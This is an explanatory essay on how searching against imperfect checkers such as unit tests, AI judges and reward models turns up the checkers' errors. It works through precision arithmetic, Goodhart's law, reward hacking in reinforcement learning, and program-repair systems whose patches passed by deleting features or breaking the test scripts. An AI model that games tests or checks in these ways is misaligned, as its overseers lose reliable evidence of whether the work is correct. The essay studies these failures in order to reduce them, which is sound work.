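# How searching against a flawed checker finds the checker's errors

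## What a checker is and what its errors do to a search

Generate and test is a method of solving problems by producing many possible answers, checking each one, and keeping those that pass. Artificial intelligence researchers have described problem solving this way since the field's early decades. Language models, programs that write text or code on request, have made it very easy to produce the answers. A programmer can now have a model write hundreds of versions of a function and keep one that passes a set of tests. Others use the method to look for mathematical proofs, security flaws in software, or prompts that lead a chatbot to break its rules. There are usually far too many answers for a person to inspect, so an automatic check sorts them.

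If a checker sometimes passes wrong answers, a long search has many chances to find one, and the searcher may end up accepting it. How often this happens depends on how rare right answers are and on whether the search drifts towards wrong answers that the checker passes.

A person searches a beach for a lost gold ring with a metal detector. The sweep across the sand is the *generator*, the process that produces *candidates*, and each patch of sand under the coil is one candidate. The detector is the *checker*, which can be any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, such as a test suite, a classifier, an AI judge, a proof checker or a person. The detector accepts a patch by beeping. A beep over a bottle cap is a *false positive*, because the checker has accepted a candidate that lacks the desired property. If the ring lies too deep and the detector stays silent over it, that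 is a *false negative*, because the checker has rejected a candidate that has the property. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are right, here the share of beeps that come from the ring. Digging up a patch shows whether the ring is there, but it takes far longer than sweeping.

Both errors are common in automatic checks of computer-written answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) mentions unit tests (short automatic tests of a piece of code), which can miss unusual inputs and so pass a faulty program. It also mentions checkers for mathematics benchmarks, which often recognise only some of the valid answers.

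The two errors affect a search differently. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a searcher can usually overcome false negatives by generating more candidates until the checker accepts a correct one. This works for a programming task, which has many correct solutions, but not on the beach, where there is only one ring. They concede that a checker might reject every correct solution to some problem, but doubt that this happens in practice. Generating more candidates does not help with false positives. Some checkers, called *exact checkers* here, have no known false positives, at least for the property as stated. Examples are multiplying two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, and running a program that verifies each step of a formal proof.

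### Precision when right answers are rare

Suppose that a share *p* of the candidates is right, and that the checker accepts right candidates at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*. Then a share *pt* of all candidates is both right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a checker accepts every right candidate (*t* = 1) and 1% of wrong candidates (*f* = 0.01), and we give it 10,000 candidates.

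| Share of candidates that are right (*p*) | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | about 50% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | about 100 | about 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The same checker judges at least 99% of candidates correctly in every row, including the last, where every acceptance is a mistake. Its accuracy on an ordinary mix of good and bad candidates is therefore a poor guide to its precision in a search for something rare. The last two rows are also hard to tell apart by the number of accepted candidates, which is about 101 when one of the 10,000 candidates is right and about 100 when none is.

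The odds that an accepted candidate is right equal the odds before the check, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *t*/*f*. The checker in the table multiplies the odds by 100. That is plenty when they start at 1 to 1, but when they start at 1 to 9,999, only about 1 in 100 accepted candidates is right. Since *t* cannot exceed 1, a checker that already accepts most right candidates can improve much only by lowering *f*. For half of its acceptances to be right, *f* must be about as small as *p*.

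Statisticians call the neglect of *p* the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then applied the same arithmetic to software that detects break-ins on an imagined network, where about twenty of the million log records produced each day come from intruders. If the software catches all twenty and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the intruders' records, that figure drops to 58%. If instead the false alarm rate rises to one in a thousand, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that people would then stop responding to them. The log volumes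 are from the 1990s and the intrusion rate was his guess, but the calculation only requires that intrusions be rare.

Running the check again does not necessarily help. If each wrong candidate had an independent 10% chance of passing each run, a majority vote of three runs would cut the false positive rate to 2.8%. But if a tenth of wrong candidates have some feature that gets them through every time, the rate stays at 10% however many runs take part in the vote. Real checkers fall between these two cases. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looked at eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight. Adding votes then makes things worse whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

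### Three ways of searching

The simplest search keeps the first candidate that the checker accepts. The formula applies directly to this search if the candidates for a given problem are independent draws from the same generator. It does not include the *search budget*, meaning the number of candidates tried or the amount of computing used against one checker. A larger budget makes the checker more likely to accept something but does not change the chance that the accepted candidate is right, which limits what repeated sampling can achieve.

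Another way is to have the checker score every candidate and keep the one with the highest score. In the beach example, this means sweeping the whole beach, then digging where the detector was loudest. Stroebl and colleagues call this ranking, to distinguish it from accepting or rejecting each candidate on its own. Machine-learning researchers also call it best-of-*n*, where *n* is the number of candidates. The result depends on precision at the very top of the scores, which can be higher or lower than precision among accepted candidates in general. On the beach it may be lower, because the loudest beep probably comes from something bigger than a ring.

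In the third kind of search, the generator adapts to the checker's feedback. The ring-hunter spends more time wherever the detector has been beeping, and ends up around the picnic tables, where the bottle caps are. One example is a program that alters code at random and builds on the versions that pass more tests. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that the checker accepts and so makes those outputs more frequent. Neither *p* nor *f* stays fixed, because the generator may come to produce more right candidates, or more of the wrong candidates that pass.

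An *f* measured on ordinary wrong candidates is therefore a poor guide to such a search. *Odds Law* (2026) instead defines the adversarial false-acceptance rate, which is the highest acceptance rate that any generator of wrong candidates could reach against the checker. A checker that passes 1% of ordinary mistakes has an adversarial rate of 100% if it always accepts one particular wrong candidate, since a generator could learn to repeat it. Proof checkers have low adversarial rates because the rules that bound their errors apply however the proof was produced, but scoring models trained on examples often do not.

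The checker's own record cannot show whether an adapting generator is producing more correct responses or more mistakes that the checker accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning against a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. The reward depends only on the share of responses accepted. Suppose that this share rises during training from 50% to 60%, while the share of mistakes among accepted responses rises from 10% to 30%. The reward goes up even though correct responses fall from 45% of all responses to 42%. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect the mistakes from the training record alone, even if it logs every response, verdict and model parameter. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the record would be exactly the same if every accepted response had been correct.

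Evidence about precision has to come from another source, such as a larger set of tests or an audit in which people examine a sample of accepted candidates. A *held-out check* is a second check of this kind that has never given the search feedback. Digging is a held-out check for the ring-hunter until he starts using the results to decide where to sweep next.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in 1975, in an article on British monetary policy. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) restates his observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The better-known, looser version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code,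 an arrangement that rewards long programs over good ones. In a search, the measure is the checker's verdict or score, and the goal is the property the searcher wants. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which further search raises the score while the true quality stalls or falls.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors.
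- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises grades by rewriting them.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that someone selects by the measure.

The regressional variant concerns a checker's false positives themselves. It occurs whenever a checker has *f* above zero and a searcher keeps what passes, even without an opponent or unusual candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure is subject to it. In the other variants, false positives become more frequent than they were when someone measured them. A generator may produce candidates unlike those used in the measurement (extremal), edit the test file so that everything passes (causal), or belong to someone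 who knows the checker and aims at its gaps (adversarial).

Regressional error by itself is fairly mild. Arbital illustrates it with an auction in which every bidder estimates an item's value correctly on average, but the winner is likely to be someone who guessed too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the effect when the score is the true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by the fraction of the score's variance that comes from quality. If quality and noise have equal variances, half of the gain in score is noise, on average. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so the candidate with the top score is still the best choice.

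Results can be worse when the errors are distributed differently. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises later formal work in which the outcome depends on how often very large values occur in the true quality and in the checker's error. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, selecting hard on the score keeps raising expected quality. As extreme errors become more common, selection first stops helping and then lowers expected quality. An ordinary sample contains too few extreme errors to show how common they are.

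In the adversarial case, scores can be corrected if we know how hard it is to cheat. Hennessy and Goodhart model people who face a published scoring formula, such as a credit score, and alter their own data to do better under it. The more weight an item carries, the more they alter it. If the difficulty of altering an item is known and doesn't depend on the item's true value, everyone inflates their score by the same predictable amount, which the statistician can subtract. Someone searching against a test suite rarely has a comparable measure of how hard it is to get a wrong program past the tests.

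### Why an attacker needs a checker

Trying many things helps only someone who can tell which of them worked. This applies to attackers who use automated search to break into systems or extract dangerous information from a chatbot. If an attacker's check passes failed attempts, a larger search leaves the attacker with more failures to sort through.

Some attackers have an exact checker. Websites usually store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, which is easy to compute from the password and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file can hash billions of guesses on their own computer and compare each result with the stored hash. A match means that the guess will open the account. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing several false passwords beside each user's real one, while a separate server records which is real. With nineteen decoys, a guess that matches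 one of the stored hashes has a one in twenty chance of being the real password, if the decoys look equally plausible. The thief can find out only by trying to log in, and using a decoy sets off an alarm. The defence lowers the precision of the attacker's check and makes false positives risky to act on.

How much a poor checker hurts depends on the expense of following up its false positives. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, analysed fraud as a search for victims in which a false positive is someone the scammer works on for weeks but who never pays. If a successful attack gains *G* and an unsuccessful one costs *C*, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of viable victims exceeds *C*/(*G* + *C*). With one viable victim in a hundred, a success must gain more than 99 times what a failure costs. The same threshold applies to candidates that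 pass a check, with the check's precision in place of the share of viable victims. An attacker whose check has a precision of 1% can still profit if following up a false positive costs a few cents and a success is worth thousands of dollars.

When following up on each target takes a lot of effort, attackers have to be very selective. Herley considers a scammer who can pick out the viable person from a random pair of one viable and one non-viable person 90% of the time. If even the most promising 1% of the population is not worth attacking as a group, this scammer's best policy reaches only about 5% of the viable victims. Getting better at telling people apart takes experience with successful attacks, which such an attacker lacks. On Herley's account, the absurd story in the typical scam email filters out sceptical people at once, so the scammer spends time only on those who reply. These limits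 don't apply to an attacker who loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, and Herley names spam as an example.

When a search targets a chatbot, the candidates are prompts, and the checker is often another model that judges whether the chatbot's reply is harmful. A false positive is a harmless reply that the checker labels harmful, such as confident instructions that would not work. Testing the instructions would reveal the error, but how practical that is depends on what they are for.

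Defenders also depend on checkers, and attackers can exploit what those checkers wrongly accept. An attacker who can run a virus scanner privately can keep altering a malicious file and rescanning it until the scanner accepts it as safe or the budget runs out. The scanner's verdict shows exactly whether that scanner lets the file through, but the attacker needs another checker to find out whether the altered file still does its damage.

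## Sampling programs until the unit tests pass

A programmer can have a language model write a function repeatedly until one version passes the unit tests. The attempts are independent because the model starts afresh each time and gets no feedback from the tests.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested a mediocre model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problem reports from software projects. With one attempt per report, the model passed the project's tests 15.9% of the time. With 250 attempts, at least one passed for 56% of the reports. The best system then available achieved 43% with a single attempt.

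Brown and colleagues distinguish *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, from the ability to pick out the correct candidate. On the MATH competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried choosing one answer per problem by majority vote, by a scoring model, or by both together. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that gained most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. For code, they counted any program that passed the tests as correct, so the 56% includes any wrong programs that passed.

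### The ceiling on one task

Take a single programming task, with *p*, *t* and *f* as in the precision formula. Let *a* = *pt* be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and let *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* be the chance that the tests accept it at all. The searcher makes up to *N* attempts and stops at the first acceptance. To succeed on attempt *k*, the first *k* − 1 attempts must all fail the tests, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1), and the next must be right and accepted. Adding this up over all *N* attempts gives a geometric series:

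S(*N*) = *a* + *a*(1 − *s*) + … + *a*(1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The factor 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N* is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The factor *a*/*s* is the precision of the tests on this task, which doesn't depend on *N*. The chance of success therefore rises towards *a*/*s* but never exceeds it. Iyengar proves that the same formula holds for a searcher who makes all *N* attempts and then picks at random among those that passed.

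Suppose a model gets a task right 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a right program | Ends with a wrong program | Ends with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 50 | 69% | 31% | under 0.1% |

In every row, 69% of the accepted programs are right.

A flawed checker lowers the success rate only slightly when there are few attempts. Iyengar shows that false positives lower it by at most *N* times *f*, compared with a checker that has none. The formula also implies that once a program has passed, further attempts at that task don't raise the success rate. In his simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping at the first pass gave about the same success rate as using the whole budget, and cost 5–25% less.

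### Why late passes are worse

Across many tasks, a program that passes after a long run of failures is less likely to be correct than one that passes early. Suppose half the tasks are easy for the model (*p* = 0.5) and half are very hard (*p* = 0.001). Suppose also that the tests accept every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones.

| Attempt | Share of unsolved tasks that are easy | Share of passes on this attempt that are false |
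|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 3% |
| 2nd | 33% | 5% |
| 5th | 6% | 24% |
| 8th | 0.8% | 67% |
| 11th | 0.1% | 87% |

The share of passing programs that are correct stays at 99% for an easy task and 9% for a hard one, no matter how many earlier samples failed. But easy tasks soon pass and drop out, so after ten failures nearly every remaining task is hard. About 91% of all passes after that point are false.

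If sampling stops after ten failed attempts, it yields a correct program for 50% of the tasks, a wrong one for 5%, and nothing for 45%. Continuing until a program passes the tests raises the share of tasks with a correct program by 4 percentage points, to 54%, and the share with a wrong one by 41 points, to 46%.

When to stop depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Another attempt is worthwhile only while the chance that the next program to pass is correct exceeds Herley's threshold, *C*/(*G* + *C*), where *G* is the benefit of a correct program and *C* is the harm of a wrong one. In this example, the searcher should stop after six attempts if the harm equals the benefit, and after four if the harm is four times the benefit.

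Real problem sets are often split this way. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Weak and strong models on the same tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with a few unit tests each. Other researchers had already published HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests per exercise, so Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the checker and the extended ones as a held-out check. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then counted how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

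The extended tests had faults too. On 28 MBPP exercises, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because of a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues dropped these exercises. They also dropped 43 others, across the two collections, where some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. They assume that a program is correct if it passes both sets of tests, so if the extended tests miss any errors, the true share of false passes is higher than the measured share.

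Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. It was steeper on exercises where fewer than 90% of passing programs were right. These were 70 of the 150 exercises on HumanEval and 128 of the 321 on MBPP.

This limits what a weak model can gain from extra attempts. Suppose a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, while only 80% of the weak model's programs that pass the tests are right. The weak model then cannot catch up, however many programs it samples. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the models they tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o, the strongest in the comparison.

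They speculate that weaker models have less "true understanding" of the exercises. The precision formula gives a simpler reason. When a model is rarely right, false passes make up a larger share of its passes, even if its incorrect programs pass the tests no more often than other models' do.

### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl and colleagues then tested how penalties for wrong programs changed the best number of attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. They subtracted nothing for the computing used. They reshuffled the 200 HumanEval programs for each exercise a thousand times and computed the average score for every limit on the number of attempts. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models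 they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

They also fitted a model with only easy and hard tasks, much like the example above. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of exercises were easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and 42% were hard, with a rate of 13%. The tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. With these figures, 16% of programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third. The stopping rule then gives the best limit on attempts for each price.

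| Cost of a wrong program (a right one gains 1) | Best number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | no limit |
| 0.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 |

The measured results varied more between models than this suggests. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, so the best limits on attempts were much higher, especially when wrong programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also have no evidence about how much harm a wrong program does in practice, which the best limit depends on most.

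### What the wrong programs looked like

To see what was getting through, Stroebl and colleagues read ten false positives chosen at random. Most had errors of logic or failed on unusual inputs:

- A function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers.
- A function that measures how deeply brackets are nested gave the wrong result for an empty input.
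- A function that prints the numbers from 0 to *n* was so slow that it ran out of time when *n* was large.

Some of these are arguable. For instance, several exercises do not specify what should happen with an empty list, so a program can fail the extended tests over a reasonable choice.

The false positives were also harder to read. Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow simple style rules, such as a naming convention or a maximum line length, and programs that passed only the original tests broke these rules more often than correct ones. Checking for style violations might therefore help identify false positives with little extra computation, though they did not test it as a filter.

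These results come from short exercises with tests written by people. Programmers often have no such tests and may ask a model to write them, which could add false negatives as well as false positives. Some of the models may also have seen the exercises and their original tests during training, and Stroebl and colleagues did not check how much this affected the results.

### A replication from October 2026

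The models in that comparison, including GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, are far less capable than current systems. Iyengar returned to the same programs in October 2026 without adding newer models, but he separated two quantities that are both called "false positive rate."

Stroebl and colleagues plotted the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Iyengar measured *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises as models get stronger. Across 17 models on HumanEval, *f* rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o. The ranking by *f* almost matched the ranking by ability, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for these models and 0.95 for ten models on MBPP.

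The two results are compatible. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. About 12% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are much harder to catch, presumably because they affect only unusual inputs, but it makes far fewer of them.

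This matters on harder tasks. A stronger model has high precision on easy exercises because it is right most of the time. On tasks where it is rarely right, it loses that advantage, but its wrong programs may still often pass the tests. An *f* measured on a weak model's mistakes would then be far too optimistic.

When a checker gives a score, adjusting the pass mark can partly correct for this, but a test suite that only passes or fails a program has no pass mark to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama 3.1 models on MATH-500, using 19 scoring models as checkers. With a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When he set a separate pass mark for each model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, this happened under only 9. The scoring models had given the larger model's answers higher scores in general, whether they were right or wrong.

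### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Mathematics problems with a known answer have an even simpler checker, a program that compares the final answer with a reference. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested whether late passes are worse here too. They had Qwen3-8B answer each problem up to eight times and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get an accepted answer, leaving out those where every attempt passed. Three mathematicians with PhDs then graded 100 accepted responses from each group, without knowing which group each came from.

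| Attempts needed | Accepted responses judged false by the mathematicians |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 responses per group, the gap between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the gap between 28% and 49% is too large for that. Only one mathematician graded each response, so how often graders would have disagreed is unknown.

"False" has a broad meaning here. An accepted response has a final answer that matches the reference, so the fault usually lies in the reasoning, though the reference can also be wrong or incomplete. Rao and colleagues gave AI judges written instructions to fail any response whose reasoning does not support its answer. In one of their examples, a problem asks for the whole-number part of √2 and for 1 divided by the rest. The model's reasoning becomes gibberish, and then the model answers 2.414, which is about right for the second quantity.

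Whether such a response is a false positive depends on what the searcher wants. It does little harm if the searcher needs only the number, but Rao and colleagues were collecting worked solutions to train another model, and for that purpose the response is a bad example.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the same broad meaning in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. They found flawed solutions with correct answers across several models and problem sets, and more elaborate sampling methods did not make them noticeably rarer. Counting a problem as solved when any of *N* attempts has the right final answer was especially misleading.

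Reasoning is not always this poor. Brown and colleagues read 105 accepted solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and judged more than 90% of them sound. Even on problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, only one of the twelve solutions with a valid reference answer had bad reasoning. However, GSM8K problems are much easier than competition mathematics, and twelve solutions are a small sample.

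In their reading, they also found a different kind of false positive, caused by a wrong reference answer to one GSM8K problem. The larger Llama 3 model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, but the smaller one did, and the checker counted it as correct.

Rao and colleagues produced this error on purpose. They replaced the reference answer with 0 in 20% of their training problems and had Llama 3.1 8B search for matching responses. It matched the false reference in 4.3% of cases with two attempts per problem and in 28.1% with sixteen.

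### Asking more judges

A searcher could try to catch bad reasoning that comparing final answers misses by having another language model read the whole solution. Rao and colleagues tried two such judges on 1,000 accepted responses from each group. One marked 12%, 18% and 24% of the responses as false, and the other 7%, 9.5% and 13%. Both sets of percentages rose from group to group, as the mathematicians' did, but were at most about half as high.

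Taking a majority vote among several judges makes the more likely verdict on each answer even more likely. This lowers precision exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of the answers are right. All judges accept the same 90% of the right answers and reject the rest, so voting changes nothing for them. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of being accepted by each judge, and the others have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because it nearly always accepts those in the first group. Precision falls from 56% to 50%.

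Voting can also raise precision when it accepts more wrong answers. Suppose instead that each judge has a 60% chance of accepting any given right answer. A large panel then accepts almost all right answers, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested this with the eight judges that shared so many mistakes on MATH-500. On those problems, nine votes from randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by a larger factor, so the condition for harm held overall, and precision fell on 61% of the problems. But the share of problems answered correctly changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, so the extra votes wasted money more than they did harm.

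Voting worked on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With nine votes, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. With 64 candidates per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points. It's hard to tell in advance whether voting will help, so Iyengar recommends testing the judges on a small set of problems with known answers.

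The gain from voting depends on how often judges make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges is *r*, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, so even a rule that demands a unanimous verdict would have let those errors through. With independent errors, this should have happened on less than one item in the whole set.

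*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten judges, which means they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Shared errors remained across model families, prompt styles and training runs, so mixing judges from different companies or giving them different instructions may not solve the problem.

### Giving up sooner and testing harder

Late passes are the least reliable, so a searcher can also save effort by abandoning hopeless tasks. Bae (2026) points out in *Give Up to Get More* that, of 221 papers on dividing computing effort between tasks, at least 13 describe methods that instead give the most attempts to the hardest tasks.

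If a searcher fixes the number of attempts in advance, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, one more attempt after *k* others adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*k* to the chance of success. This gain is largest when *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). A tenth attempt therefore helps most on a task the model solves one time in ten. It adds little on an easy task, which earlier attempts have probably solved, or on one the model almost never solves.

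To use this, the searcher needs to know which tasks are hopeless. Bae judged this from a related model's past success rates on the same tasks. With an average of 16 attempts per task, the share solved on the hardest set rose from 14% to 27%. The improvement remained when the checker rejected 20% of right answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones, because on hard tasks that is enough for false passes to rival real ones in number.

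Better tests reduce false passes. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* describes a 2026 system in which a model looks for valid inputs that make candidate programs give different outputs. Adding these inputs to the test suite exposes programs that had passed only because the tests didn't include a case they fail on. In the mixed example above, tests that accepted 0.1% of wrong programs instead of 1% would raise precision on the hard tasks from 9% to 50%.

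## Repairing software until its test suite passes

Automatic program repair applies generate and test to existing software. The search starts with a buggy program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. Each candidate is a *patch*, a change to the program's code, and the checker accepts a patch if the changed program passes every test. A patch must leave the rest of a large program working, including parts that few tests cover. The generator usually receives the test results before its next attempt, so its attempts are no longer independent.

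### GenProg's 55 fixed bugs

In 2012 Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt, Forrest and Weimer reported that their system GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, at a cost of $8 each. The programs included gzip, a compression tool, and the interpreter that runs code written in PHP. GenProg imitates evolution:

1. It makes many variants of the faulty program by deleting statements or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the code.
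2. It runs the test suite on each variant and counts how many tests pass.
3. It keeps the variants with the highest counts, changes them again and repeats until a variant passes every test.

In practice the counts gave the search very little guidance. For most of the 105 bugs, only one test failed at the start, so a variant could beat the original program only by passing every test, and the count could not show whether it was close to a repair. The RSRepair paper reports that RSRepair, which picks its changes at random, found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

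### Passing patches and correct patches

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 414 patches that GenProg had produced. They ran each patched program on the inputs in the original test suite and compared its output with the correct output. Only 110 of the patched programs produced the correct output for every input. The other 304 had passed in 2012 because of faults in the test scripts.

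For libtiff, an image file library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only the exit code, a number a program returns when it ends, normally zero if nothing went wrong. A patched program could produce a ruined image and still pass, and 137 of the 155 libtiff patches got through this way. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch could change GenProg's verdict by breaking the script. In the slides for their talk, Qi and colleagues show one accepted patch that makes the interpreter exit at once with code zero. Of the 196 PHP patches, 167 failed a proper test. Libtiff and PHP account for all 304 failures.

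Qi and colleagues then compared the 110 patches that did pass with the developers' fixes, and for every wrong patch they had a test that exposed the error. Five patches were correct, and these fixed two of the 105 bugs. So about 1% of the patches that passed with the original scripts were correct, and under 5% of those that passed once the faults in the scripts were removed.

Of the 110 passing patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or making a function or program stop early. Often the failing test was the only one that used a certain feature, so removing the feature made the failure go away without breaking other tests. One patch left gzip unable to do ordinary decompression. In libtiff, a patch removed a whole safety check that contained a mistake, which reopened a known security hole through which a remote attacker could run code on the victim's machine.

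Since nearly all the patches were deletions, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. It tries these changes in a fixed order and has fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug, compared with tens of thousands for the earlier systems. The table compares Kali with GenProg, RSRepair and AE, a system related to GenProg that tries to skip patches equivalent to ones it has already tested.

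| System | Bugs tried | Reported as fixed | With a patch that really passes | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the others on both counts. Deleting code is occasionally the right repair. Both of GenProg's correct fixes were deletions, and for two of the three bugs Kali fixed correctly, the developers' own fix also only removed an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but found that its wrong patches often pointed to the line that needed changing.

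They also tested whether better tests would lead GenProg to better patches. They repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added one more test for each of those bugs, GenProg found no patches, probably because its search space contained no correct ones for these bugs. This is the case *p* = 0 in the precision formula, where a better checker can only make the search return nothing, which is still better than installing a bad patch.

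Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to how a program behaved, so there was nothing to repair. They also expected patches that delete code to pass the tests less often where the tests cover more of the program.

### When a larger search finds fewer repairs

GenProg could only delete and copy existing statements, so an obvious remedy was to let a system make more kinds of change. Long and Rinard (2016) measured the effect in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, using two systems, SPR and Prophet. Both can write new conditions, such as running a statement only if a variable equals zero. They build the same patches, but SPR uses hand-written rules to decide which to test first, while Prophet uses a statistical model of past human repairs.

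Long and Rinard dropped the 36 deliberate changes and tried 16 search spaces on each of the remaining 69 bugs. No space contained a correct patch for 45 of these bugs, and for most of the other 24, no space contained more than one. They ran both systems on those 24 bugs for up to 12 hours per search. The table gives Prophet's results for three of the spaces, combining the figures that Long and Rinard list separately for PHP and the other programs.

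| | Baseline | Richer conditions | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| – a correct patch passes first | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| – a wrong patch passes first | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| – nothing passes within 12 hours | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Passing patches found, all 24 bugs | 2,849 | 11,415 | 8,102 |
| Correct patches among them | 25 | 19 | 11 |

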